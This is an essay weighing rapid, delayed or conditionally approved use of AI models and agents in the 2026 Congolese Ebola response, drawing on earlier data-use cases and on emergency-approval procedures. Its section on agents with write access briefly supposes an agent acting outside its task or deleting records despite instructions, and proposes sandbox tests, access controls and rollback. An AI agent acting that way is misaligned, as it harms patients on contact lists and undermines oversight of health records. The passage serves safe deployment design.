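The United States has closed USAID and left WHO. Its CDC has lost hundreds of staff, including specialists in pathogens such as Ebola, according to the British magazine Prospect (2026). Other donors have also cut aid. *Rejection and fatigue* (Bergeron, 2026), a bulletin from the aid organisation CARE, relays health workers' reports of growing difficulties after funding cuts severely weakened the Congolese health system. Training an epidemiologist takes years, but a ministry can open a software account in an afternoon. Supporters of fast deployment argue that software can take over some of the missing staff's work.

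The best objection comes from KFF, a health policy organisation. Its *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) found that the US had moved about as quickly as in the two largest earlier outbreaks and had committed far more money early on. The US pledged $375 million in the first two months, compared with $21 million provided in the first six months of the West African epidemic. US health funding for the DRC was also slightly higher in the year before this outbreak than in the year before the 2018 one, at $165.8 million against $146.4 million. The cuts were real, but it is hard to show that they slowed this response.

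Supporters can reply that pledges don't immediately supply trained workers. KFF counted $910 million in pledges from all donors for the joint response plan, but CEPI reported that only $333.2 million had been paid out by 24 August. KFF also found that the State Department bureaus now leading the US response had lost staff, and that the US no longer formally coordinates with WHO. Emergency money also arrives only after someone has detected the outbreak, and this one had spread for about three months before anyone did.

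That last point is weaker than it looks, because Prospect blames the late discovery partly on tests that missed the virus and on problems transporting samples, and a language model would have fixed neither. The shortage of people is a decent reason to use AI for the desk work of absent analysts, but AI doesn't help much with the work that has to happen in the villages.

### Comparing AI with the system that exists

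Critics of AI tend to list its possible errors without comparing them with those of existing methods. The share of new cases from outside the contact lists, already 60% to 70% in August, had passed 80% by mid-November, according to remarks by Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa CDC, in The Rio Times. Even a tool that misses a third of the people it should find compares well with that. Supporters also point out that exhausted officials misread notes and mix up names, and that nobody tests their accuracy beforehand.

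But the existing system is failing largely for reasons that software can't fix. European data from the month Kaseya spoke show that teams were following 81.6% of the contacts they had identified. The larger problem seems to have been contacts whom nobody had named, and patients who distrust the response have good reason not to name them. In HIFA's *Africa CDC and WHO call for urgent, community-led action to contain Ebola* (2026), which reproduces a WHO release, Kaseya says that stopping the outbreak "will come from communities".

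Basic supplies were short as well. A community health worker in Nizi told AP that she and her colleagues lacked boots and bought disinfectant with their own money. Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026) reports that Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, complained of slowness in North Kivu. The charity also warned that clinics without supplies had become places where the virus spread.

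Supporters could accept all this and still say that a free AI account doesn't divert resources from anyone. That is mostly right, although the same tired staff have to find time to set the system up and check its output. A worn-out team is also the least likely to notice a well-written mistake. Supporters reply that this team already writes its reports late at night, with mistakes that nobody counts.

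That answer is fairly convincing for drafting, and someone could test it by counting the errors in both kinds of report. It is much less convincing for an agent that edits the contact list, because a tired reviewer might never see the change.

### The chatbots people will use anyway

One argument for deploying at once is that if officials refuse to provide an approved tool, staff will use their own accounts. A data clerk can paste field notes into a consumer chatbot from a phone without the ministry's permission. The ministry then won't know which model the clerk used or where the patients' names went, and nobody will be able to trace a wrong figure in a report. A supervised system would at least give the ministry a record and someone to call.

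There seems to be no survey of how many Ebola responders use chatbots, so this is a plausible inference from what is easy to do. The makers of LOVS already used commercial coding assistants, and doctors in the region are getting medical AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenEvidence partner to bring medical AI worldwide* (2026) reports that the two companies are offering free clinical decision support in about 100 countries, including Uganda.

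The argument from informal use covers only what staff can already do on their own. A clerk with a private account can summarise notes but can't connect the chatbot to the national case database. Informal use is therefore a reason to offer staff a safer chatbot quickly, but not to give an agent write access or press a developer for a model it hasn't released. Official approval might also increase the total patient data sent to AI companies, because cautious staff who had avoided chatbots would start using the approved one.

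Supporters can answer the objection about data by saying that a ministry, unlike a clerk, can negotiate terms. They don't have a good answer to the objection about write access, but many may not want write access.

### Access for poorer countries

When the companies announced their offer, OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, said, "Access to medical knowledge shouldn't depend on geography." The equity argument applies the same principle to surveillance. If officials in Berlin or Atlanta may use a frontier model in an emergency, it is unjust to tell officials in Bunia, the capital of Ituri, to wait for a safer one, especially when their people are the ones dying. Refusing the model on their behalf can also be condescending, since Congolese scientists have more experience of Ebola than most of the people who would refuse it to protect them.

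Nadler was talking about a reference tool for doctors, which by his count American clinicians consulted 42 million times in August. That is quite different from a system that ranks contacts in a war zone. The Straits Times also reports that some critics worry that systems trained mainly on data from rich countries may not fit local practice. OpenEvidence says it adapts the tool to each setting, which implies that equal access to the same product isn't enough.

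People in the affected area may also see the offer differently. In Orlando Advocate's *Ebola treatment capacity expands in DR Congo as WHO issues new guidelines*, WHO's Director-General says that these communities feel, "perhaps rightly", that the outside world only wants to protect itself. Outsiders could easily strengthen that suspicion if they brought in surveillance software while clinics still lacked malaria medicines.

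A company that helps in an Ebola outbreak also gains good publicity and a relationship with a ministry, and may gain access to data it couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenEvidence did not disclose the financial terms of their partnership. Antena 3's account of the work with Claude doesn't explain what happens to the digitised notebooks afterwards.

Supporters reply that mixed motives are normal in medicine, where vaccine makers profit too, and that patients care whether the help works. They can point out that every vaccine agreement CEPI funds includes terms on equitable access. A ministry could likewise forbid a company to train on its records or advertise the work. This is a good reply, but the ministry would have to accept some delay while it negotiated those terms before uploading any records.

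### Speed that comes from preparation

The fastest deployments in this outbreak involved tools that people had tried before. RTI, a research institute that has supported Congolese surveillance for over a decade, was able to activate a data platform within 24 hours of the declaration because responders had already used it in the 2025 Bulape Ebola outbreak. Similarly, CEPI wrote that the speed and equity of a vaccine response depend on what is in place on the first day. Its two leading vaccine candidates reached human trials in 12 and 13 weeks because they used existing technology. Although CEPI wanted to move quickly, it did not propose skipping the trials.

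Supporters reply that no tool has a record in outbreaks until someone uses it in one. RTI's platform had a record in 2026 only because someone had used it in 2025, and if every ministry waits for another to go first, no frontier model will ever have one. The DRC also can't count on a long quiet period for testing, since Ebola returned within about a year of the Bulape outbreak.

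## The case for waiting until the system is tested and affected people have a say

People who favour waiting think a new tool shouldn't first be used in an outbreak on patients in a war zone, who can't refuse it and have little hope of redress if it harms them. They consider an emergency the worst time for a first trial, because errors do the most harm then and overworked staff are least likely to notice them.

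The case for waiting grew mostly out of criticism of earlier technologies. In *Ebola*, his 2016 study of phone records in Liberia, Sean McDonald objected to work that relied on "the social license created by disaster to experiment with the lives of those affected". Responsible Data, a network of people who work on data ethics, quoted that passage the same year and rejected the assumption that such experiments can't make a disaster worse. In 2021 the campaign group Human Rights Watch called for independently supervised assessments before aid agencies start any new programme that collects sensitive data. Nobody prominent seems to have demanded that responders to the Congolese outbreak avoid frontier models until testing is over, so the argument for that has to be put together from these older ones.

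In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* (2026), Tony Oweke argues that companies and governments increasingly deploy AI across borders with no accountability to the people it affects. Oweke is a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. One of his examples is cancer-detection software that was trained on data from rich countries and misdiagnoses patients elsewhere. He thinks such harms come from deploying a technology worldwide without shared standards, not from bad faith. He also thinks oversight matters most at the point of deployment, when the receiving government may have little insight into how the system works.

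Oweke wants the UN to coordinate common rules, but he doesn't discuss outbreaks or ask anyone to wait. His proposal is awkward in a humanitarian emergency because a UN agency may itself be deploying the system.

### People who cannot refuse

A contact tracer in Mongbwalu might ask a woman whose sister has Ebola to name the people she and her sister have met, and write her answers in a notebook. She could stay silent, but she may fear that her sister's care depends on her answering. If someone later gives a scan of the notebook to a language model, she probably won't hear about it, and she can't agree to the tracing but refuse the use of the model.

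Ordinary contact tracing also goes ahead without signed consent, so the lack of consent alone is not enough reason to wait. Critics who accept contact tracing need a further objection to the model, and there are two good ones. A person's data may now go to a foreign company, and that person has become a subject in a trial of the company's product.

It is much harder to let people opt out of a program that ranks contacts for home visits than out of a trial run during an epidemic, such as the vaccine trials in this one. A volunteer can decline an experimental vaccine and still get treatment. A ministry could rank the contacts who object by hand, but it turned to the program because it lacked the staff to do that.

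People who favour waiting often ask for a collective say, through local health workers, religious leaders or representatives of displaced people. This is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for individual consent, because a chief's approval may not mean much to a woman the chief never consulted.

She would also struggle to get redress. If she misses a visit because the system ranked her low, nobody tells her. Even if she found out, she would need a lawyer and a court with power over the deployer, and UN agencies have immunity. Errors may also be more common for people like her. Tornimbene, Leiva Rioja and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the power of artificial intelligence for disease-surveillance purposes*, a report from a WHO forum, warn that AI models have so far lacked procedures for coping with scarce data in poor regions and for failures that affect marginalised groups. But she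 would find it no easier to sue an exhausted official who forgot to visit her. The lack of redress is a reason to create a complaints route, and it supports waiting only until one exists.

### Phone records in the West African Ebola epidemic

In 2014 some epidemiologists thought phone companies' records could help stop Ebola in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea. These call detail records show who called whom, when, and through which mast. Researchers hoped to use millions of them to map how people moved and where the virus might go next. The Economist's *Waiting on hold* (2014) argued that the records would help and complained that they were hard to get. Brookings (2016), the American think tank, published a similar case for using them immediately, provided that companies first removed names and phone numbers.

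The legal basis for using the call records was weak. McDonald examined the Liberian case under privacy and property law, including the risks of using the records for migration analysis and contact tracing without callers' consent. He found that the people involved had hardly discussed the legal dangers of collecting identifiable data and sending it abroad. He also thought they should have treated the modelling as an experiment, since nobody had shown that it worked in such an emergency.

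The best evidence on whether phone tracking helped contain Ebola comes from neighbouring Sierra Leone, where the anthropologist Susan Erikson was doing fieldwork when the epidemic began. Her team conducted over 70 interviews. *Cell Phones as an Anticipatory Technology* (Erikson, 2018) concludes that the tracking had no demonstrable effect.

She gives several reasons. The method assumed that one phone meant one person, but people in Freetown lent, swapped and shared phones. One 17-year-old had owned six phones in five years, and a health counsellor carried four because calls between networks cost more. Near the border where the outbreak started, thousands of people had no coverage. The researchers had also borrowed their approach from a study of malaria in Kenya, which estimated the movements of nearly 15 million subscribers. Estimates were good enough for that study, but a contact tracer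 needs to find a specific person at a specific address.

Her evidence is stronger against tracking individuals than against mapping general movement, which can still work when some people share phones. She also did not compare districts with and without phone data, so "no demonstrable effect" doesn't prove there was none. In *Evidence and future potential of mobile phone data for disease disaster management* (2016), Cinnamon, Jones and Adger were more hopeful about phone records, though they too wanted more attention to data quality, law, ethics and which people the records represent.

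The part of her criticism that applies best to AI is about wasted effort. People pressed local phone companies to send customer data to laboratories in Boston when the companies could have been extending networks for medical teams. A few months spent with Sierra Leonean phone users before the epidemic would have exposed the main flaw.

### The registration of Rohingya refugees

Data that people give for one purpose can also be used for another. In 2018 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the government of Bangladesh jointly registered Rohingya refugees who had fled atrocities in Myanmar. Refugees gave family details, photographs and fingerprints, and received a "Smart Card" that they needed for food and medical care. Bangladesh then used the data to send Myanmar lists of people for possible return. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021),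 Bangladesh had submitted at least 830,000 names to Myanmar by early 2021.

The legal basis was a data-sharing agreement that UNHCR and Bangladesh signed in January 2018, together with the refugees' consent. Human Rights Watch disputes the consent. Of the 24 refugees it interviewed, 23 said they had believed the registration was only for the card, services and a headcount. One noticed after leaving that his receipt, printed only in English, had "yes" ticked for sharing his data with Myanmar. The only refugee who remembered being asked said he hadn't felt able to refuse because he needed the card. UNHCR's policy required a full data protection impact assessment beforehand, but staff said they had carried out several lesser risk assessments instead.

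Myanmar cleared about 42,000 people for return. Twenty-one of those interviewed by Human Rights Watch had learned they were on the list, and all of them went into hiding in other camps. When Human Rights Watch published its findings, Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to go back.

UNHCR denied wrongdoing. It said that staff had explained every purpose and obtained consent, that refugees could have had the card without agreeing to share data, and that its monitoring had found no harm. It conceded that a fuller explanation might have helped in some cases. Twenty-four interviews can't show how many of the hundreds of thousands who registered had misunderstood. But UNHCR staff had said in public in 2018 that the exercise was not linked to repatriation, which makes the refugees' account easier to believe.

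The risk was foreseeable. In *The UN’s refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, Rahman recalls writing in 2017 that the data could be used to push refugees to return against their will, and that biometric records are almost impossible to get rid of once an agency has shared them.

The case is relevant because the contact records in Ituri are also sensitive, although it involved no AI and the registration wasn't for disease control. A language model would make old notebooks much easier to search, so a promise to use them only for Ebola would matter more and be more tempting to break. Even if a ministry deletes its own database when the outbreak ends, it can't be sure that every copy made by a partner is deleted too.

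### When patients hide

Since patients who distrust the response may not name their contacts, anything that deepens the distrust makes surveillance worse, however good the software is.

Distrust has done great damage in this outbreak. Two women died of Ebola around the end of May in Kpangba, a camp of about 30,000 people, according to Al Mayadeen's *DRC Displacement Camps Struggle to Contain Ebola Outbreak* (2026). Residents didn't accept the cause of death and drove the health teams out, and in mid-June the teams still couldn't follow the women's contacts. In Mongbwalu, 18 patients fled the hospital after attackers burned the isolation tents, according to Geo News' *Ebola patients flee in attacks on Congo health facilities, hobbling response* (2026). Only four had test results by then, and one was positive. allAfrica's *La résistance communautaire complique la riposte contre Ebola en Ituri*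 (2026) reports that by late August, Congolese authorities were seeing new cases fall in the parts of Bunia where people followed the prevention measures. Deaths outside treatment centres continued in districts where some residents denied the disease or refused to cooperate.

People were angry about burials, doubted that Ebola was real, or wondered why so much money had suddenly arrived, and AI caused none of this. The argument for waiting is that an untested foreign system that stores the names of the sick could confirm their suspicions, above all if the names leaked or its errors led police to the wrong house. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured this effect.

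Still, a small loss of trust could cancel out a technical gain. Suppose patients name half of their contacts and teams reach 80% of those named, which is about the follow-up rate in Africanews' *More people seeking treatment for Ebola as trust grows* (2026). The teams would then reach 40 of every 100 contacts. A tool that raised follow-up to 90% would increase that to 45. But if rumours about the tool led patients to name only 44 of every 100 contacts instead of 50, the teams would again reach about 40. The figure of one half is a guess, since nobody can count the contacts patients don't name.

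Trust can also recover. Medical staff in Bunia told Africanews in July that more people were coming for treatment. *Fighting fear* (Kahondwa, 2026) describes health workers and religious leaders going door to door to counter misinformation. Supporters of AI could fairly argue that a tool that got an ambulance to people sooner would build trust too. The disagreement is partly about whether to explain the system before switching it on, or to switch it on first and rely on its results to build trust.

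### The people harmed by waiting

People who die because a useful tool went unused didn't consent to that either. Ngorora (2026) reports in *How Ebola Became the Deadliest Outbreak in DR Congo's History* that staff at Mongbwalu's hospital were due to operate on a patient on 7 April, more than a month before anyone identified the virus. About a month later, a surgical assistant, an anaesthetist and a member of the post-operative team were dead. A tool that warned the surgical team might have saved them, and few people would have minded that nobody had consulted the community.

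Those who favour waiting can answer that the lack of laboratories was a bigger gap. The head of the Ebola response told Ngorora that Ituri had none at first and now has more than 12. In Geneva Health Files' *Emergency Humanitarian Response ≠ Public Health Epidemic control* (2026), the physician Sivakumaran Murgasampillay argues that responders treat security and rural access as outside constraints when they should treat them as central to the epidemic. If he is right, a few months without a frontier model do little harm. But that answer assumes the tool is of little use, so it gives no reason to withhold one that would find cases sooner.

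An emergency is not always the wrong time to start. During the COVID-19 pandemic, as Tornimbene and colleagues recount, Greece used an AI system to choose which arriving travellers to test. Border staff tested both the people it rated high-risk and those about whom it had little information, and the results improved its later predictions. Testing the second group helped reveal the system's mistakes. A program that ranks Ebola contacts lacks this check if teams visit only the highest-ranked people, because they never learn which of the others fell ill. Teams could also visit some contacts chosen at random, but each of those visits would replace one to someone who looked more likely to be infected.

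The case for waiting is also much weaker when the data are public or don't describe individuals. An agency doesn't need villagers' consent to read published news. HealthMap, which scans news and official reports, flagged the West African Ebola epidemic nine days before WHO announced it in March 2014. Erikson thinks the press made too much of this, because health officials in Freetown were already discussing Ebola in the first week of March. She objects that the alert achieved little, but doesn't suggest that it hurt anyone. An agency could have run such a tool from the first day and lost only some time.

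Médecins Sans Frontières has an app, Antibiogo, that reads photographs of laboratory dishes to help technicians judge which antibiotics work against a bacterium. It runs offline, and the technician makes the final decision. A wrong reading could still harm a patient, so the app needs testing for accuracy, but the arguments about consent and reuse hardly apply. Summaries of public reports are an intermediate case. They expose no private records, but a summary that falsely names a displacement camp as infected could provoke violence against everyone there.

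### How much testing would be enough

Waiting until a system is tested amounts to refusing it if the wait has no end point, especially when companies replace their models every few months. None of these critics says what error rate would be acceptable or how many weeks to wait, though they do say what kinds of evidence they want.

Human Rights Watch makes the most specific demands. It wants an independent body to supervise the assessment of risks to people's data, and wants that assessment finished before collection begins. The assessment should consider local history, which in Bangladesh would have included earlier forced returns. People should be able to withdraw their consent later, and donors should require yearly audits. A ministry could meet all these demands and still have an inaccurate model, because they cover only how data is handled.

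Tornimbene and colleagues ask for rigorous evaluation, checks for bias, and the involvement of local communities in the design. They also suggest synthetic datasets, which imitate real records without containing any real patient's data. A ministry could use these to test how a model handles misspelt surnames or half-legible notes without putting anybody at risk. The next stage would be to run the model during a real response, hide its output from the field teams, and compare its list of cases and contacts with theirs. This would reveal contacts the model missed and cases it invented, but not how people in the villages would react to the system.

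McDonald would presumably also require a clear legal basis for every transfer of data abroad. Erikson's objection is harder to meet, because testing software cannot provide a health system. She argues that such technologies will always depend on a working primary health system, and that people in Freetown told her the health system was what they wanted.

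## The case for emergency approval on conditions set in advance

Conditional approval is meant to avoid both a rushed first trial and an indefinite delay. Before an emergency, a ministry or agency decides which AI systems its staff may use in one, who may use them, within what limits and until when. When an outbreak comes, officials check the system against those conditions instead of debating from scratch whether to trust AI.

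Nobody seems to have written such a procedure for outbreak surveillance software. The nearest thing is the EU's emergency derogation for high-risk AI, but the duties it would suspend do not apply yet. Medicine has had emergency procedures for years, and two are detailed enough to borrow from: WHO's Emergency Use Listing and the Emergency Use Authorization of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, vaccines and medical devices.

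### How WHO lists a product

WHO created the first version of its procedure in response to the West African Ebola epidemic. According to the *Emergency Use Listing Procedure* (2022), WHO received two applications for Ebola vaccines and listed neither, and it listed seven of the 25 Ebola tests submitted. Many of the test makers sent poor data, and WHO lacked standards and reference samples for judging the tests. It later revised the procedure so that most of the work could happen before an emergency.

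In that early phase, a group of outside experts agrees which standards apply to a product, examines the manufacturer's data and sends WHO a recommendation. The manufacturer updates the file as its trials progress. A PHEIC normally triggers a listing decision, although the Director-General can allow the procedure in a lesser emergency. WHO then convenes an advisory group, which starts from the finished report and usually makes its recommendation within five working days.

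To qualify, a product must target a serious disease that could cause an outbreak and that existing products don't adequately address. The manufacturer must have proper quality controls, promise to finish developing the product, and have the remaining studies under way. WHO accepts less certainty about safety and efficacy than it normally would, because the disease is dangerous and there are few alternatives.

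A listing generally lasts 12 months. WHO can extend, restrict or revoke it, and can remove the product as soon as the emergency ends. Manufacturers must promptly report any change that might affect how the product performs. WHO publishes its findings, sometimes including refusals. UN agencies and governments use the list when deciding what to buy, but each country decides whether to allow a product.

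### How the FDA authorises one

In the United States, the health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify emergency use, on the basis of an actual or potential emergency. Under FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), the agency may then authorise a product that meets four criteria:

- The disease is serious or life-threatening.
- The evidence as a whole makes it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective".
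- The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
- There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

"May be effective" is a lower standard than the FDA uses for normal approval. The word "potential" applies to both benefits and risks, so the agency can count unproven benefits but must also count risks that nobody has observed yet.

The FDA attaches conditions to each authorisation. Health workers and recipients get fact sheets that explain what is still unknown, and recipients learn that they may refuse. Manufacturers of unapproved products have to keep records, and the FDA arranges for someone to monitor and report adverse events. It can also restrict who administers the product and how the manufacturer advertises it. The authorisation ends with the declaration, or earlier if the FDA revokes it, for instance because new data show the product doesn't work.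 If the authorisation lasts more than a year, the FDA must tell the manufacturer in writing what is preventing full approval.

When the FDA has reviewed the data beforehand, it is prepared to decide "within hours or days". It can also authorise a product before an emergency reaches the country, but it expects only fairly mature products to qualify for this, except in a catastrophe. If a health ministry applied the same rule to AI, its pre-approved model would rarely be the newest.

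### How a language model differs from a test kit

Much of this carries over to AI, since a ministry can gather evidence about a model before an outbreak, weigh likely benefits against likely risks, and set an end date. The rule about alternatives is also useful, though awkward to apply. Officials can write situation reports without AI, so a drafting tool would fail a strict reading of the rule. But the FDA can treat an alternative as unavailable when there isn't enough of it to meet the need, and a ministry that is short of analysts could make the same argument about them.

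The analogy is weakest on changes after approval. WHO's list of Bundibugyo tests, which is organised by product code, includes the RealStar Filovirus Screen RT-PCR Kit 1.0 from the German company altona Diagnostics, code 441013 (WHO, 2026). A box with that code will hold the same reagents next month. But a developer may replace a model on its servers overnight with a version that is better on average and worse at reading handwritten French dates. An agent can also change without any update from the developer. Yang and colleagues propose agents that adjust their rules for issuing alerts as epidemiologists confirm or dismiss earlier ones. After enough adjustments, the system in use would no longer be the one the approver tested.

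A model also differs from a vaccine because it has no fixed dose. Researchers can study a vaccine's harm per injection, but a model's risk varies with the task. A clerk can ask it to add up a table and then ask it which village to quarantine. One wrong figure can reach every donor on a mailing list. An approver therefore has to limit the model's tasks, the data it uses and who receives its output.

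A faulty test kit gives wrong results, but a model with access to the right tools could also email them to a journalist or edit the patient register. A fact sheet would also protect people on a ranked contact list much less than it protects patients, because those on the list can't easily opt out.

### WHO's conditions for large models

WHO's guidance on large multi-modal models (AI models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images) fills some of these gaps. WHO issued it in 2024, revised it in 2025, and still listed it as current guidance on its *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* web page in May 2026. The recommendations are about health care in general and are not binding.

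WHO recommends that governments, where resources allow, have a regulator assess and approve such models for health care. Companies should have to prove that a model meets the requirements, and governments could make them disclose how it performed in internal tests. Developers, and the providers who build health products on their models, should assess the effects on safety, human rights and data protection. An independent auditor should check those assessments before and after the model comes into use, and the public should be able to read them.

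Deployers should also keep a model out of settings it doesn't suit, such as places poorly represented in its training data, and warn users prominently about known risks and about errors that have already harmed someone. They may also be responsible for suspending the model where no law requires it. WHO wants health workers to learn to avoid automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's answer uncritically.

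The recommendation about procurement may be the most useful for the DRC. Even if a country has no suitable law or regulator, its government can demand transparency, risk assessment and outside audits when it buys a model. If it accepts free credits instead, it would have to write those terms into the donation agreement.

WHO is stricter about clinical decisions. It says governments should allow experimental use of unapproved models for clinical decision support only in authorised trials, though they can set up supervised tests in real settings. A situation report isn't a clinical decision, but ranking which contacts to visit comes close to one.

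Tornimbene and colleagues add that nobody should regard language models as producing "correct answers". Someone therefore has to check the figures in every draft, even after months without a mistake.

### A worked authorisation for situation reports

A model that drafts Ebola situation reports is a good first candidate because the possible gain is clear (an hour's work instead of a day's, according to WHO Africa) and a person can read each report before it is sent out. The terms below are adapted from the medical procedures and WHO's guidance, and the numbers are only suggestions. No agency is known to have issued similar terms.

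| Condition | Terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger and users | The health minister declares an Ebola outbreak. Only trained staff of the emergency operations centre may use the model. |
| Permitted data | Counts by health zone, laboratory totals, follow-up rates and published reports. No names, phone numbers, contact lists or scanned notebooks. |
| Permitted actions | Return a draft to the person who asked for it. No access to email, the web or any database. |
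| Model version | One named version with fixed settings and instructions. After any change, staff stop using it until the new version passes the same tests. |
| Human sign-off | A named epidemiologist checks every figure against its source and signs the report before release. |
| Logs | The ministry keeps inputs, drafts, corrections and signatures until a year after the outbreak. |
| Power to stop | A named duty officer can stop use immediately. Only the approving body can restart it. |
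| Incident notice | Recipients get a correction the same day. The approving body, the developer and WHO get notice within 24 hours. |
| Expiry | 90 days or the end of the outbreak, whichever comes first. Renewal requires a published count of errors. |

Before any outbreak, staff could test the model on data from 100 days of earlier epidemics and compare its drafts with verified figures. The test should include traps, such as two health zones with similar names or a missing laboratory sheet. Vaccination is another good trap. In a Bundibugyo outbreak, a model familiar with older reports might write that teams are vaccinating contacts with the vaccine licensed against the Zaire species of Ebola virus, although nobody has approved a vaccine for Bundibugyo.

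Even if a test of 100 independent drafts found no serious errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no serious errors in 100 drafts is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. With one report a day, a 3% rate would mean two or three serious errors in 90 days, so the epidemiologist still has to sign. The ministry should also count the serious errors in reports that people write unaided, since 3% might be an improvement.

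The limits on data exclude one of the tasks language models do best, which is reading messy notebooks. A ministry could authorise that separately, perhaps with a model on its own machines, once it has decided who may keep the scans. The argument over patients' records would then not delay approval of the easier case.

The 90-day limit is much shorter than WHO's 12 months because developers replace models often. The ministry would also need the developer to promise to keep the approved version available. If the developer withdraws it anyway, staff will have to write the reports by hand again, so they should keep in practice.

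### If the system can change records

An agent with write access needs a new authorisation with different tests, because approving a report before release does not check the agent's changes to a database.

Staff should first run the agent on a copy of the database filled with invented patients, including two women with the same name in one village, and count its wrong changes and its attempts to act outside the task. The database's access controls should limit what the agent may do, because it may fail to follow an instruction not to delete records but can't delete them if its account lacks permission. At first the agent should only propose changes for a person to accept. Later the approver might let it add entries, but merging or closing them should still require a person.

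A daily sum would catch some errors. Suppose the list starts at 1,603 contacts, the number in Ituri on 21 May. If teams add 120 people and properly close 75 entries, the list should end the day at 1,648. If it ends at 1,647, someone has to find the missing person before the next morning's visits. The sum would catch two people wrongly merged into one entry but not a wrong address, so staff would also need to compare a random sample of entries with the paper forms.

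Stopping an agent is harder too, because its bad entries remain after it stops. The duty officer must be able to cut off its access and restore the old entries without erasing what people have added since. The log must therefore record the old value, the new value and the approver's name for every change. If an error may have left someone without a visit, 24 hours is too long to wait for notice, and an hour would be more reasonable. A first authorisation might last 14 days, with any learning from feedback switched off. A ministry may well find that an agent saves little time under these terms, in which case it shouldn't use one.

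### Will officials keep to the conditions?

Critics can argue that officials will waive the rules as soon as people are dying. The medical procedures give them ways to do so. WHO may consider a product that doesn't meet all its eligibility criteria if the applicant justifies the exception. The American procedure requires fact sheets, and monitoring of unapproved products, only as far as is practicable in the emergency. In March 2020 the FDA authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients with COVID-19, after President Trump promoted it. It revoked the authorisation in June after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work.

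That case also shows that an agency can reverse a bad decision within three months, partly because the procedure specified when to do so. Emergency reviewers also withhold approval. WHO turned down or left unlisted most of the Ebola tests, and it listed only three of 33 applications for Zika tests. An expiry date helps because somebody has to sign again for the use to continue. It would also help to keep the decision away from the team whose work the tool reduces and from any office that has used the tool to raise money.

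Conditions set in advance would not stop a determined minister, who can order new database permissions as easily as a new policy. But the minister would have to overrule a written condition, and people could later see who had done it. This protection is modest, and it is more useful for a drafting tool than for an agent.

### The days that approval takes

The other objection is that the checks use up the time they are supposed to save, and the 2026 outbreak provides some evidence for it. WHO's *Invitation to manufacturers of in vitro diagnostics for Bundibugyo virus* (2026) asked for applications on 29 May, 12 days after the agency declared the PHEIC. By 19 June, more than 20 manufacturers had been in touch, and WHO had invited the makers of five products to send full dossiers, according to its *Update on EUL for Bundibugyo Virus IVDs* (2026). The first listing came on 2 July, 46 days after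 the PHEIC declaration (WHO, 2026). If cases double every 14 days, they grow almost tenfold in that time.

Laboratories didn't wait that long. On day 45 of the outbreak the reference laboratories were relying mainly on altona's filovirus kits, according to *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 45*, an update from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS). WHO didn't list altona's kit until 29 July. *2 additional tests listed under the EUL for IVDs* (WHO, 2026) records that by 7 August WHO had also listed a kit for Radione, the platform that in May it had wanted laboratories to validate or invalidate. The wait for a listing therefore probably held up testing for much less than 46 days, though it may have delayed purchases by UN agencies. This is an uncomfortable defence of conditional approval, because it means the response went ahead without that approval. Altona's kit did at least have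 a European CE mark, so it wasn't an unknown product.

A better reply is that WHO did the work during the emergency that its own procedure recommends doing beforehand. The procedure allows about a month for the first review of an application that arrives mid-emergency, but five working days for a recommendation when the experts' report is ready. A ministry could approve a drafting tool even faster by signing the authorisation in advance, to take effect on the day the minister declares an outbreak.

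Preparation only helps if it fits the emergency that comes, which the GeneXpert test did not. A model approved in January may be well behind the best one available in June. For situation reports, the ministry can avoid this problem by preparing a test for models rather than a particular model. If the 100 old reporting days and their verified figures are ready, staff could probably test a new model on them in a day or two and authorise it on the same terms. An agent would take longer, because someone also has to set up its permissions and rehearse restoring the records.

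## Does AI surveillance gain time that saves lives?

The calculation in favour of speed assumed that a faster tool would let responders start controlling an outbreak five days earlier. Nobody has shown that any AI system did this in the 2026 Ebola outbreak. Language models probably save hours of desk work, and automated alerts have sometimes gone out shortly before official ones. The biggest gain would have come from noticing Ebola during the two or three months when it spread unrecognised. Whether software could have done that depends on whether anyone had published or broadcast anything about the early deaths.

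### Google Flu Trends and the COVID-19 alerts

In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate how many Americans had flu. The CDC's figures came from doctors' reports and appeared about two weeks late, so an accurate estimate from searches would have gained substantial time.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) compared Google Flu Trends' estimates with the CDC's figures. Flu Trends was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and at one point its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's. A simple projection from the CDC's older figures did better than Flu Trends, although combining the two did better still. Lazer and his colleagues were university researchers with no stake in the product, which makes this one of the few independent checks in the field. It also set a sensible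 standard by testing whether the new tool beat a simple alternative that officials already had. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

The automated alerts about COVID-19 were accurate, but they gained less time than people often claim. The Associated Press reported in February 2020 that HealthMap had issued an alert about pneumonia in Wuhan shortly before midnight on 30 December 2019, Boston time, and rated its seriousness at three out of five. ProMED, whose human editors circulate outbreak reports, published a more detailed notice about half an hour later. BlueDot, a Canadian company that also scans news automatically, warned its clients on 31 December. Wuhan's health authority published a notice the same day, and WHO's China office and EIOS both picked up the news.

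Automated systems such as BlueDot gained hours at most over the first official notice from Wuhan, and they relied on what doctors and officials in the city had already written. Some journalists reported that BlueDot beat WHO by nine days, but they counted to a WHO statement of 9 January. WHO had known about the outbreak since 31 December and had published its own notice on 5 January.

### What evaluations of EIOS have measured

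The most useful independent evaluation is *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge, 2022). It compared jumps in the number of flu reports from HealthMap and EIOS with laboratory counts for 24 countries between 2013 and 2019. The jumps revealed 175 of 238 flu epidemics, but only 22 of those within two weeks of the start.

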